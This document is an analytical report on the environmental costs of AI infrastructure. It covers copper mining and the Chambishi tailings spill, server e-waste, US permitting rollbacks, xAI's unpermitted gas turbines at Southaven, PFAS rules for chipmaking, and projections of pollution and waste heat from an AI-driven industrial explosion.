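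The US embassy called the spill the sixth-worst tailings accident ever by volume. That ranking is hard to believe even if Drizit's figure is right, because two collapses in Brazil and others in Canada, the Philippines, Spain and Guyana each released several million cubic metres.

The two sides also disagree about the cause. In a stock exchange filing, the parent company blamed heavy rain and thieves who had damaged the dam's lining, while a professional regulatory body alleged flaws in the dam's design and operation.

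Sino-Metals paid for lime and drinking water and initially offered $580,000 in compensation, which the government considered too little, according to Africa Confidential's *Government demands Sino-Metals increases pay out for dam collapse*. A compensation scheme that began in July 2025 left out most households and required people to sign broad liability waivers, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Mining company takes Zambia pollution case to Supreme Court* (2026). One woman said the company offered her $150 if she promised never to sue or talk about the spill.

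A group of 176 residents is suing for $80 billion, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Has Environmental Laws and Standards On Paper*. That is about $450 million each and roughly three times Zambia's annual economic output, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual damage. The company argues that 27 of the residents signed away their claims, while their supporters say they signed under duress, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre. The lawyer Syachalinga explains in *Zambia's toxic spill* (2026) that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the government to join the case before it would hear the company's appeal against a trial. The court also remarked that the full effects of such pollution may take a decade or more to appear, by which time a farmer who accepted $150 may have no claim left.

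### How much of this is AI's fault?

No copper mine supplies AI alone. Refiners sell nearly pure copper on a world market, so a company that buys cable for a data centre usually can't tell which mine the metal came from. This is also true of copper from Congo, where residents near the Chinese-controlled COMMUS copper and cobalt mine filed a $6.3 million lawsuit in November 2026 alleging that pollution had made people ill, according to MiningMX's *Congo residents sue Chinese-owned mine for $6.3m over pollution* (2026).

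The simplest way to divide responsibility for the harm from copper mining is by share of copper use. Data centres would then be responsible for about 2% of the harm in 2030, and AI for perhaps half of that. The same 2% share of the Chambishi spill would make all data centres responsible for about 1,000 of the official 50,000 cubic metres.

Another approach looks at which industries make new mines necessary. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes about 75% of the 2025 growth in demand for the main energy minerals to the energy sector, chiefly grids, batteries and renewable power. Data centres fall into the remaining quarter, but the new grid lines that serve them count as energy, so they account for more of the growth than this split suggests. Their share is still much smaller than that of electric cars and power grids, which replace fossil fuels that also cause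 damage.

Dividing blame by share of demand works reasonably well for cleared land and tailings, which grow with output, but badly for a dam collapse, because a better dam could have held the waste from the same amount of copper. The mine's owner and the regulator who let it operate bear most of the responsibility for a collapse. Buyers share some of it if they could have asked for safer copper and didn't. The demand shares also assume ordinary growth, and much faster industrial growth would raise them.

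### The global tailings standard

After Brumadinho, the mining industry's main international association (the ICMM), the UN's environment programme and a group of investors wrote the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020. It requires owners to publish information about each dam, name a senior executive who answers for its safety, pay for independent reviews and plan for emergencies with the people downstream. Dams whose failure could kill many people must withstand a flood or earthquake with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year.

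The ICMM's members, who account for roughly a third of the industry, promised to comply with the standard by August 2023 at their most dangerous dams and by August 2025 at the rest. The owner of the Chambishi dam is not a member. The standard is voluntary, and it doesn't cover most of the thousands of dams that are owned by smaller firms or other state companies, or that have no owner. Campaign groups also object that it allows new upstream dams, which Brazil and Chile have banned. Still, following the standard at Chambishi would have required outside engineers to check the lining and the dam's capacity for heavy rain.

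A data centre company could require its copper to come from mines that meet the standard. Chips are the largest expense in an AI data centre and copper adds little, so paying somewhat more for copper would hardly affect the budget. The difficulty is tracing the metal through traders and smelters.

### What happens to old servers

The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, according to the UN's Global E-waste Monitor, and only 22% was recorded as properly collected and recycled. Peng Wang and colleagues projected in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI would add 0.4 to 2.5 million tonnes in 2030, assuming servers last three years.

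The upper figure of 2.5 million tonnes is almost certainly too high. Nvidia's server with eight H100 cards weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Servers scrapped in 2030 after three years would date from 2027, when memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers. That is about 2.5 million machines of this type, weighing 320,000 tonnes, or about 0.4% of all electronic waste in 2030. Racks, batteries and cooling equipment would add to that, but probably not enough to reach 2.5 million tonnes.

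Servers may also last longer than three years. Large technology companies depreciate theirs over five or six years, and while chips are scarce, operators keep old ones running on lighter work. While shipments grow quickly, the weight discarded each year stays small compared with the weight shipped. If shipments grow by 50% a year and servers last five years, it is only 13%. If growth stops, discards catch up with shipments within five years.

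Keeping servers longer reduces waste but can raise emissions. On an average grid, a new card that did an H100's work with half the electricity would save more than a tonne of CO2 a year, offsetting its manufacturing emissions in about ten weeks. On a very clean grid, that would take almost four years. But a company short of chips would run both cards, so emissions would rise.

Recycling works best for the heavy parts. Recyclers recover about half of the copper in discarded products, according to S&P Global, and a data centre's thick cables are easier to collect than the thin wiring in a phone. Recyclers recover hardly any rare earths, partly because operators shred hard drives to protect customers' data, which mixes the magnets into the scrap. More recycling would also do little to reduce mining during the build-out, because most of the copper going into data centres now will stay in use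 for decades.

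## Do environmental rules keep up?

A government can act on pollution by requiring a company to get a permit before it builds a plant, limiting what the plant releases while it runs, or making the polluter pay for the damage afterwards.

Permit requirements can prevent harm, and getting a permit takes months or years. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators have a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution. A project that needs federal money or approval may also face a wider environmental review. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) reports that the fullest version takes about four years on average.

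Limits on releases usually take longer, because regulators have to show that a substance does harm, choose a level and defend it in court. The United States banned the solvent TCE 13 years after the toxicological review that supported the ban. Unlike most permits, a limit can cover plants that already exist.

Liability is the slowest way to repair damage, and some Superfund clean-ups in Silicon Valley have taken more than thirty years. But it also covers chemicals that nobody had thought to regulate, and a company that expects to pay for damage may be more careful from the start.

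Companies can build data centres faster than regulators or courts act. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. At that speed, a site can run for years before a new limit or a lawsuit affects it.

### Subsidised fabs and environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they fund or approve it. Agencies must also consider alternatives and publish the effects they expect, but the law doesn't limit pollution.

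In 2022 Congress offered $39 billion in grants for American chip factories, and a factory that took the money could need an environmental review. The Building Chips in America Act, which President Biden signed in October 2024, exempted many of these factories. A subsidised factory can skip the review if construction began by the end of 2024, if its federal help consists only of loans or loan guarantees, or if grants cover no more than 10% of its cost.

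Supporters from both parties argued that reviews could hold up fabs for years while other countries built theirs. Such delays do happen, as when Micron announced a memory plant near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a long federal and state review of a site with large wetlands.

Opponents, including the Sierra Club, pointed out that residents would lose a chance to learn about a fab before it opened. Exempt fabs still need air and water permits, so the loss of information about acids and solvents is modest. The loss is larger for PFAS, because American water permits seldom limit these chemicals and a review may be the only public document that discusses them.

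### What the EPA changed in 2026

Several EPA actions in 2026 would make it easier to build data centres and the power plants that serve them. Some were guidance on how the agency interprets existing law and took effect at once, while others were still proposals in mid-October.

| Measure | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency engines | Confirms that some may run up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies to support the grid | Guidance, May 2026 |
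| Off-grid power plants | Places them outside the Acid Rain Program | Guidance, July 2026 |
| Start of construction | Lets builders lay concrete pads, pipes and wiring before they have a major air permit | Proposed 11 May 2026 |
| Environmental review | Cuts the fullest reviews to about two years, narrows them and exempts more projects | Proposed 24 June 2026 |
| Smaller air permits | Lets states drop public notice and the 30-day comment period | Proposed 7 July 2026 |

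The last of these drew the most opposition. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA received more than 4,200 comments before the 21 August deadline. Nearly 200 campaign groups and the attorneys general of 14 states objected. Supporters included Ohio's environmental agency and the American Petroleum Institute.

The proposal covers "minor" sources, a legal category that can include large installations. A source of nitrogen oxides is usually major if it could emit 250 US tons a year (about 227 tonnes), though the threshold is lower for some industries and in places with dirty air. Suppose a data centre has 100 backup diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, which emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Together they would emit about 1.9 tonnes an hour and reach the threshold after 118 hours. A company that agrees to run them for no more than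 100 hours a year can get a minor permit for generators with the combined capacity of a medium-sized power station.

The EPA correctly says the proposal leaves emission standards unchanged, but in this example the main limit on pollution is the cap on running hours. Neighbours who never hear of the permit can't check whether 100 hours is realistic, or whether there are several such sites along the same road.

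The Acid Rain guidance will probably affect emissions less than its critics fear. The programme makes power plants buy and trade permits for sulphur dioxide and limits their nitrogen oxides. Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs* that, under the guidance, neither requirement applies to plants that serve only a data centre. But natural gas contains very little sulphur, and the programme's nitrogen limits apply to coal boilers. The bigger loss is information, because the programme also makes plants measure their emissions continuously and report them publicly. At Southaven, researchers had to use satellites to detect the pollution from Colossus 2's turbines.

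The EPA (2026) argues that the Acid Rain Program applies only to plants that sell electricity or have to report to the Department of Energy as generating units. Off-grid plants do neither. It adds that these plants help the US keep its lead in AI and protect households from higher electricity bills. The concern about bills is reasonable, since a company that builds its own power supply doesn't make other customers pay for new power lines. But its plant can still pollute the neighbours' air.

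The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that could raise health risks from pollution or shift costs onto families. Seventeen of them mention AI or data centres in their text or official justification. The group also reports that the Justice Department filed only 16 civil complaints in cases referred by the EPA, a record low.

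The number of actions doesn't show how much pollution they will cause. The 30 include proposals that may never take effect, and the group acknowledges that nobody has calculated their combined effect on health. The fall in enforcement would worry me less if cleaner behaviour explained it, but nothing suggests that it does.

The US has no national limit on the process gases that chip fabs release, but the EPA has made large fabs report them every year. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end that reporting for most industries, including chipmaking. Without it, outsiders would have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

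### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, wanted power sooner than the grid could supply it. In South Memphis it ran as many as 35 gas turbines, for months and without pollution controls, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. The temporary turbines ran under a 364-day rule. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent ones. Campaigners appealed, and the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, the Tri-State Defender reports.

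By then xAI was installing more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator had told the company in July 2025 that these turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months, which made them "mobile" and "temporary".

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, disagreed. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April. Its complaint described at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. In a later request for an emergency order, the NAACP argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and more than 100 feet long are hardly mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down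 Gas* (2026).

The NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice say the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual threshold for a major source. They also allege the turbines could emit up to 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. The major-source threshold for any one hazardous pollutant is 10 tons.

The nitrogen oxide figure is plausible. Turbines without filters typically emit 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, so 495 megawatts of them running all year would emit about 2,000 tonnes (2,200 US tons). With filters, the same plant would emit about 170 tonnes, below the threshold.

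While the dispute went on, Mississippi's permit board unanimously granted a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines on 10 March 2026. Every speaker at a local hearing three weeks earlier had opposed the permit. The Mississippi Free Press reports that the permit requires pollution controls and that the new turbines would replace the 27 without permits. An xAI representative told the board that the permit went "above and beyond" the law. The NAACP and two other groups appealed the following month, calling the decision rushed.

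Meanwhile, the temporary fleet kept growing. By July, state regulators counted 69 turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney (2026) in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. That was more than twice as many turbines as the company had acknowledged. At the end of July, the company said it would take another year to remove them all, according to Campbell (2026) in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. By the NAACP's account, the first turbines had arrived a year earlier.

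On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and end it, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's model Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support national security work. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the EPA backed the request in July. This is awkward for the agency because, according to Earthjustice, it had earlier ruled that turbines like these need permits before they run.

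Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to stop the suit. On 19 October she let the government join the case but held that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to end a citizen's suit on its own. The government had already tried to appeal, and she called the appeal premature (Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). On 30 October she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the plant is not a mobile source. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said the court didn't have to share it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

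Neither ruling settles whether xAI broke the law or what it should pay, but the rulings still allow private lawsuits, which matter when regulators won't act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had predicted that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that such suits can go ahead even where a state agency has approved the plant.

xAI's strongest defence is that it asked the regulator first and followed the answer. Punishing a company for that seems harsh, and a judge may take it into account when setting a penalty. It is a weaker argument for letting the turbines go on running without filters, since the people downwind never agreed to the exemption.

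The penalties also look small beside the income at stake. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy data firm, that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, 495 megawatts would bring in about $13.6 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 1% of that, or about a quarter if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. The company would have earned none of this income while it waited for the grid.

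A fine of $124,426 a day comes to about $45 million a year. Qiang and colleagues attribute 4.4 early deaths a year to the larger 2026 fleet, which at $10 million each comes to a similar amount, $44 million. A fine that size could therefore push a company to install filters, which cost less than the damage they prevent. But it works only if the company expects to pay, and for most of this case both the state and federal governments were telling it that it wouldn't have to.

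### The missing limits on PFAS

American law limits PFAS in drinking water but mostly not at factories. In 2024 the EPA set a drinking-water limit of 4 nanograms per litre for PFOA and PFOS. In May 2025 it said it would keep that limit but give water companies two more years, until 2031, to meet it.

The water company and its customers are responsible for filtering the water. Lenny Siegel, the campaigner from Mountain View, knew of no American fab with a limit on the PFAS in its wastewater, according to Bloomberg's *As Chips Race Spews ‘Forever Chemicals,’ Startups Emerge to Destroy Them*, published in 2025. Tests at one American plant found up to 623 nanograms per litre, about 156 times the drinking-water limit, although a sewer or river would dilute it before anyone drank it.

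The national standards for fab wastewater date from 1983. They limit fluoride and cap the total concentration of a list of toxic organic compounds, mostly solvents, at 1.37 milligrams per litre. PFAS aren't on the list. Even if they were, the average PFAS concentration in the industry's own survey, 840 nanograms per litre, would be less than a thousandth of the cap, which is far higher than anyone would now accept for PFAS.

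A state can write a PFAS limit into a single plant's permit, but it would have no national limit to copy, and the standard tests miss many of the compounds that fabs use. Gradiant, which sells equipment for destroying PFAS, told Bloomberg that uncertainty about the rules is the biggest barrier to wider use of the equipment. Gradiant has an interest in stricter rules, but the argument makes sense. A fab that installs treatment now might find in five years that the law requires a different kind, while waiting costs it nothing in the meantime.

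### Europe's exemptions for chips

In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed that the European Union ban nearly all PFAS. The proposal treats about 10,000 substances as one group, which avoids the old pattern where regulators banned one PFAS and industry switched to a similar one.

The original proposal gave chipmaking one of the longest exemptions, 13.5 years from the date the law takes effect. If the law took effect in 2028, fabs could keep using PFAS until 2041, 18 years after the proposal. A 2025 revision included an option to let chipmakers continue without a fixed end date if they control their releases. The EU's chemicals agency planned to finish its assessment in 2026. The European Commission then has to draft the law, and member states have to vote on it.

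The conditional version could easily prevent more pollution than a deadline in the 2040s. Chipmakers have no substitute for many of these chemicals, so a deadline that late does little to change what a fab discharges in 2030. A duty to capture the waste could start as soon as the equipment is ready, depending on how strict the conditions are.

Europe's rules on fluorinated gases have a similar gap. Interface points out that these rules and the PFAS proposal cover substances that chipmakers use, which puts environmental policy in conflict with the EU's plans for more fabs. The 2024 regulation phases out hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), most of them refrigerants, by gradually cutting a sales quota to zero in 2050. HFCs that suppliers deliver directly to chipmakers for etching and chamber cleaning don't count towards the quota. CF4, SF6 and NF3, which cause most of the climate damage from fabs, aren't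 HFCs, so the quota doesn't cover them. The EU's carbon market also charges aluminium smelters, but not fabs, for their CF4 emissions.

The gap could matter more if European production grows. Interface estimated that the EU's chip industry emitted the equivalent of 11 to 14 million tonnes of CO2 in 2021. It projected that emissions would rise fourfold to eightfold, possibly to more than 100 million tonnes, if the EU reached its goal of making 20% of the world's chips by 2030.

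The upper figure looks too high. TechInsights forecasts 247 million tonnes for the whole industry in 2030, and a fifth of that is about 49 million, close to Interface's best case. The EU is also unlikely to reach a 20% share. Its auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected only 11.7%, which would be about 29 million tonnes.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea make most AI chips, so their rules matter more for fab pollution than those of Europe or the US.

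Taiwan charges large emitters a carbon fee on emissions from 2025 onward. The standard rate is NT$300 (a little under $10) per tonne of CO2 equivalent above the first 25,000 tonnes. Companies with approved plans to cut emissions pay NT$50 or NT$100. The law covers NF3 along with the other fluorinated gases. At the full rate, the fee on the 225 kilograms of emissions from making one Nvidia H100 would be about $2, a negligible addition to the card's price.

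The fee matters more to the engineers who run the burners. A fab that cuts its NF3 emissions by one tonne a year saves about NT$5.2 million ($165,000) a year at the full rate. At the lowest rate it saves a sixth of that, which may not pay for a better burner.

Taiwan also requires environmental assessments for science parks, the industrial zones that house most of its fabs, but a court ruling against an assessment does not always stop the work. In January 2010 the Supreme Administrative Court upheld a ruling that cancelled the assessment for an expansion of the Central Taiwan Science Park, where a maker of display panels had built a plant. The government let the plant keep operating, and the residents who had sued settled in 2014.

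South Korea's national carbon market, which began in 2015, covers its big chipmakers. The law's list of six greenhouse gases did not include NF3, which Samsung left out of its own totals until 2024. The companies also received most of their emission allowances for free, so the market put little pressure on them.

Korea has both tightened and loosened its chemical safety rules in response to events. In 2012 a leak of hydrofluoric acid at a chemical plant in Gumi killed five workers, sent thousands of residents for medical treatment and ruined nearby crops. The government responded with a much stricter law, which took effect in 2015. In 2019, after Japan restricted exports of hydrogen fluoride and photoresists to Korea, the Korean government shortened some chemical approvals from 75 days to 30 so that domestic suppliers could fill the gap. Since 2025 companies have had to register a new chemical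 in full only if they make or import at least a tonne of it a year, ten times the previous threshold.

That higher threshold suits chipmaking, which uses many chemicals in small amounts. It also means regulators learn less about the newest substances in a fab as output grows.

### Local moratoria

Towns and counties can respond almost immediately by refusing new projects for a while. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents learned of a secretive project near the wells that supply their drinking water. Many other American towns and counties have since passed similar pauses. The pauses are usually short, and officials use them to write rules on noise, water and zoning.

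A moratorium can also shift the damage elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and started again in 2022 with strict efficiency requirements. In the meantime, developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Singapore's grid runs mainly on gas and emits about 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, while peninsular Malaysia's burns much more coal and emits over 0.7. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore emit at least 260,000 tonnes more CO2 a year in Johor than in Singapore.

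Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The grid operator has in effect refused to connect new data centres around Dublin since about 2022. Several developers responded by asking for gas connections to generate their own power.

Such pauses protect local water better than they limit warming. A town that refuses a data centre protects its own aquifer, but a local ban reduces warming only if the project is never built or moves to a cleaner grid.

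### When pollution fell while output grew

Chipmakers have cut a pollutant while expanding. In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a group of the industry's national associations, promised to cut emissions of fluorinated process gases to 10% below their mid-1990s level by 2010. Its members reported a cut of 32%, although the industry's silicon use had at least doubled. So emissions per square centimetre of silicon must have fallen by about two-thirds or more, or 7% to 8% a year.

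No government ordered this. The companies had working alternatives and a common target that kept any one firm from gaining by doing nothing. They measured their own emissions, so the exact figure deserves some caution. For its 2020 target, the council switched to emissions per area of silicon, which allows total emissions to rise with output. The direct emissions of the 29 companies that Interface tracks grew by 77% between 2015 and 2021.

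The Acid Rain Program is the clearest success of regulation. American power plants emitted about 95% less sulphur dioxide in 2023 than in 1990 while generating over a third more electricity. Emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by an average of nearly 10% a year over that period. Cheap gas also contributed a lot to the decline by replacing coal.

Rules can also delay cleaner equipment. In 2006, developers proposed SunZia, a power line to carry wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona. Construction began in 2023, after years of reviews and route changes. The line serves about 3.5 gigawatts of wind turbines. If those turbines run at 35% of capacity and replace gas power, each year of delay added nearly 4 million tonnes of CO2.

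The same problem arises at Southaven on a smaller scale. If the NAACP's appeal delays the 41 turbines with pollution controls while the temporary, unfiltered ones keep running, the air gets worse. The NAACP would reply that a court should stop the unfiltered turbines anyway. Which side is right depends mainly on whether the company would shut down its data centre if it had to, which it hasn't yet had to do.

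There is a good case for faster permits when the new plant is cleaner than the one it replaces. An exemption that covers both solar farms and unfiltered gas turbines loses this advantage because it doesn't favor the cleaner plant.

### The race between output and intensity

The IEA forecasts that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which is growth of 14.4% a year. To keep the resulting pollution constant, pollution per kilowatt-hour has to fall by 12.6% a year (1 ÷ 1.144 = 0.874).

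Neither the cuts under the gas pact nor the fall in sulphur dioxide was that fast, and CO2 is expected to fall much more slowly. The IEA's forecasts imply that data centres' emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by only around 1.4% a year to 2035.

Delays in regulation are harmful when output grows 14.4% a year, because at that rate it grows 3.8-fold in ten years. This assumes the pace lasts for ten years, and fabs are probably growing more slowly. Even at 5% a year, their output would nearly double during the 13.5 years of Europe's proposed PFAS exemption.

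A single large cut in emissions can offset years of growth. The filters missing at Southaven would cut nitrogen oxides by a factor of 11.5. If output grew by 14.4% a year, emissions would take about 18 years to return to their original level. Power plants don't commonly filter out CO2, so offsetting growth in CO2 emissions would require steady cuts through cleaner electricity.

A late rule also does more good for some pollutants than others. Suppose a regulator could cut releases by 90% today but waits ten years. In that time the growing industry releases as much as it would in 21 years at today's rate. Acting today would have cut that to about two years' worth. If the pollutant is nitrogen oxide, the air clears within days once the rule takes effect, though people it has already harmed don't recover as easily. If it is PFAS or CF4, nearly all of the extra 19 years' worth will still be in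 the water or the air.

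## What if AI automates industry itself?

Most forecasts of AI's environmental footprint assume that people still run the factories, mines and power plants. If AI systems and robots took over that work, industry could grow much faster, and so could its pollution. Estimates of the effect range from a few per cent more energy use in 2035 to an economy that doubles every year or two.

### A few per cent more energy

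The IEA, working with the OECD, forecasts that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. It estimated task by task how much AI could raise productivity, then how much energy the richer economy would use. Energy demand rises by less than the economy does because most of the extra growth is in office-based services and in rich countries, where another dollar of output takes little energy. The IEA also finds that energy policies and technologies will affect demand far more than this growth will.

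Even this modest scenario could add more CO2 than data centres do. With today's mix of energy sources, using 1% to 4% more energy would add 350 million to 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The lower figure equals the IEA's forecast of emissions from all data centres in 2035. Ten years at the higher figure would warm the planet by about 0.006°C.

### Factories that build factories

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a much faster future, in which physical output grows very fast once AI and robots can do all the labour, including making more robots. They expect this industrial explosion to begin with AI systems that direct human workers through phones and sensors, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and the number of robots would at first double about once a year. Eventually, machines far smaller than today's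 might double in number within days, as fruit flies can. They call their work a rough research note, and the last stage is very speculative.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for the robot stage. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. For example, steel mills buy ore, coal and electricity, and toolmakers buy steel. Binder then added data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

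The calculation starts by assuming labour is free and all output goes into building more capacity. Suppose factories worth $100 million produce $95 million of buildings and machines a year after paying for materials. If $10 million of that replaces worn-out equipment, the other $85 million enlarges the factories, which grow at a rate of 0.85 a year. The calculation is harder with 398 industries, because machine makers run short of steel if steel output lags. The mathematician John von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

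For the real tables, the growth rate Binder calculates with free labour also happens to be 0.85 a year, if plants run around the clock except for maintenance. The rate compounds continuously, so output grows 2.3-fold in a year.

A $30,000 robot that does $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks, so including robots and chips lowers the growth rate only to 0.79. Doubling the equipment that mines and fuel producers need, to allow for poorer ores and a costlier power supply, lowers it to 0.70. Allowing an average of one month for new equipment and six months for new buildings to start work lowers it to 0.59, and output then doubles every 1.2 years. If people also consumed as much as a standard economic model predicts, the rate would be 0.32, and output would double every 2.2 years.

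### What the growing economy would make

Heavy industry makes up a much larger share of the economy in this calculation than it does today. Machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1% of output, and primary metals such as steel rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. Construction is the largest sector, at 19.5%. Robot making accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

Most of the pollution would therefore come from furnaces, cement kilns, mines and power plants, and only a minor part from chipmaking chemicals. In the identity for harm, output would rise, and so would intensity, the average pollution per dollar, because making metal pollutes more than selling insurance does.

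Scarcity would do little to slow mining. Binder finds that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, because these mines are a small part of the economy. But mining would still dig up an enormous amount of rock. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of it still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly 800 million tonnes more.

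A single doubling in an industrial explosion would require miners to dig about 210 billion tonnes of copper ore, as much as 27 years of critical-mineral mining at the 2024 rate. This assumes that the ore averages 0.43% copper and that mills recover 87% of the copper. Binder expects the copper content of newly mined ore to fall to about 0.37% along the way.

Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring at about half the weight. Making 400 million tonnes of it would leave about a billion tonnes of red mud, far less waste than producing the copper would. But smelting it would take about 6,000 TWh, nearly a fifth of the electricity the world uses in a year.

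The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated economy that can change its production methods, and finds that it would grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months. Part of the gain comes from cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last thirty years ties up resources that could have gone into new factories. This kind of growth would produce a lot of scrap. Another part of the gain comes from production methods dating back as far as 1947, which used more workers and less equipment.

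Pollution controls also don't produce more equipment, so an economy built only to grow as fast as possible would leave them out. But including them would slow growth very little. Controls that added 2% to the capital cost of every plant would lower the growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.58.

### Why fossil fuel is faster

Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow if electricity replaced fuel in every industry and all of it came from one kind of power plant. The rates below allow for the cost of robots and chips but not for construction delays.

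| Energy supply | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 52-fold |
| Fossil fuel, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 18-fold |
| Nuclear at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 12-fold |
| Solar with four-hour batteries at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 9-fold |
| Solar with four-hour batteries at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 6-fold |

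A gas plant is cheap to build, and its owner pays for the fuel over the following decades. A solar farm with batteries incurs nearly all of its lifetime cost at the start. This difference matters moderately at today's interest rates, but it matters a great deal when the same resources could go into factories that double within a year. Solar without batteries reaches 0.68 at 2030 costs, but the factories would have to stop at night.

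After five years, the fossil economy would be more than five times the size of the solar one. A country or company in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to burn fuel, even if every AI system did exactly as its owners asked.

That lead would shrink as people used up the oil. By Binder's figures, people have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil. Doubling the world's buildings and equipment with today's methods would take 700 billion to a trillion of the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels. Burning that much would emit about 300 to 430 billion tonnes of CO2 and warm the planet by 0.14 to 0.19°C.

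Costlier oil and gas slow the fossil economy, and Binder's figures suggest that solar with batteries would overtake it once oil and gas needed roughly nine times as much equipment per unit. The projected fall in clean-energy costs would also raise the growth rate for solar with batteries to 0.49 by 2035, which could shrink the gap between clean and fossil growth from 0.42 to about 0.09. Coal is the main worry because it would last through many doublings.

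The headline rate of 0.59 per year is probably too high for an economy that runs on clean power. It allows for a costlier grid, but the rates for solar with batteries and for nuclear are lower even before construction delays. Those delays would reduce the solar rate from 0.45 to about 0.40, a doubling every 1.7 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly says that an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

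The warming from the fossil route would depend on how long it lasted. Suppose an automated economy's emissions start at 350 million tonnes of CO2 a year, 1% of the world total, and grow at a continuous rate of 0.58 a year, doubling every 1.2 years. After six years, or five doublings, the economy has emitted about 19 billion tonnes and added less than 0.01°C. After twelve years, or ten doublings, it has emitted about 620 billion tonnes and added nearly 0.3°C, and the total keeps doubling at the same pace. Switching to clean power after six years would prevent almost all of the damage, but by year fourteen the economy would already have caused most of a degree of warming.

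### The heat from energy use

Clean power would still produce waste heat. Almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, whether it drives a motor or lights a room. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole Earth. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Today, waste heat matters mainly in big cities.

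The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so one watt per square metre is 510 terawatts (TW), about 25 times the world's current energy use of about 20.5 TW. The time needed to grow 25-fold is the natural logarithm of 25, about 3.2, divided by the growth rate. That is about 5.5 years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, and about 108 years at an ordinary 3% a year.

The shorter figure assumes that the whole world's energy use grows at full speed from the start. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity to take about four years and the second about two, because today's economy has too few factories that make machinery. If world energy use followed that path and then grew at a rate of 0.59 per year, it would reach 510 TW after about nine years.

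Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat that reaches the surface against the heat the Earth radiates to space:

warming = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ (S × (1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). When Q is 1, the formula gives a warming of 0.3°C. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Based on the usual estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming would be nearer 0.75°C.

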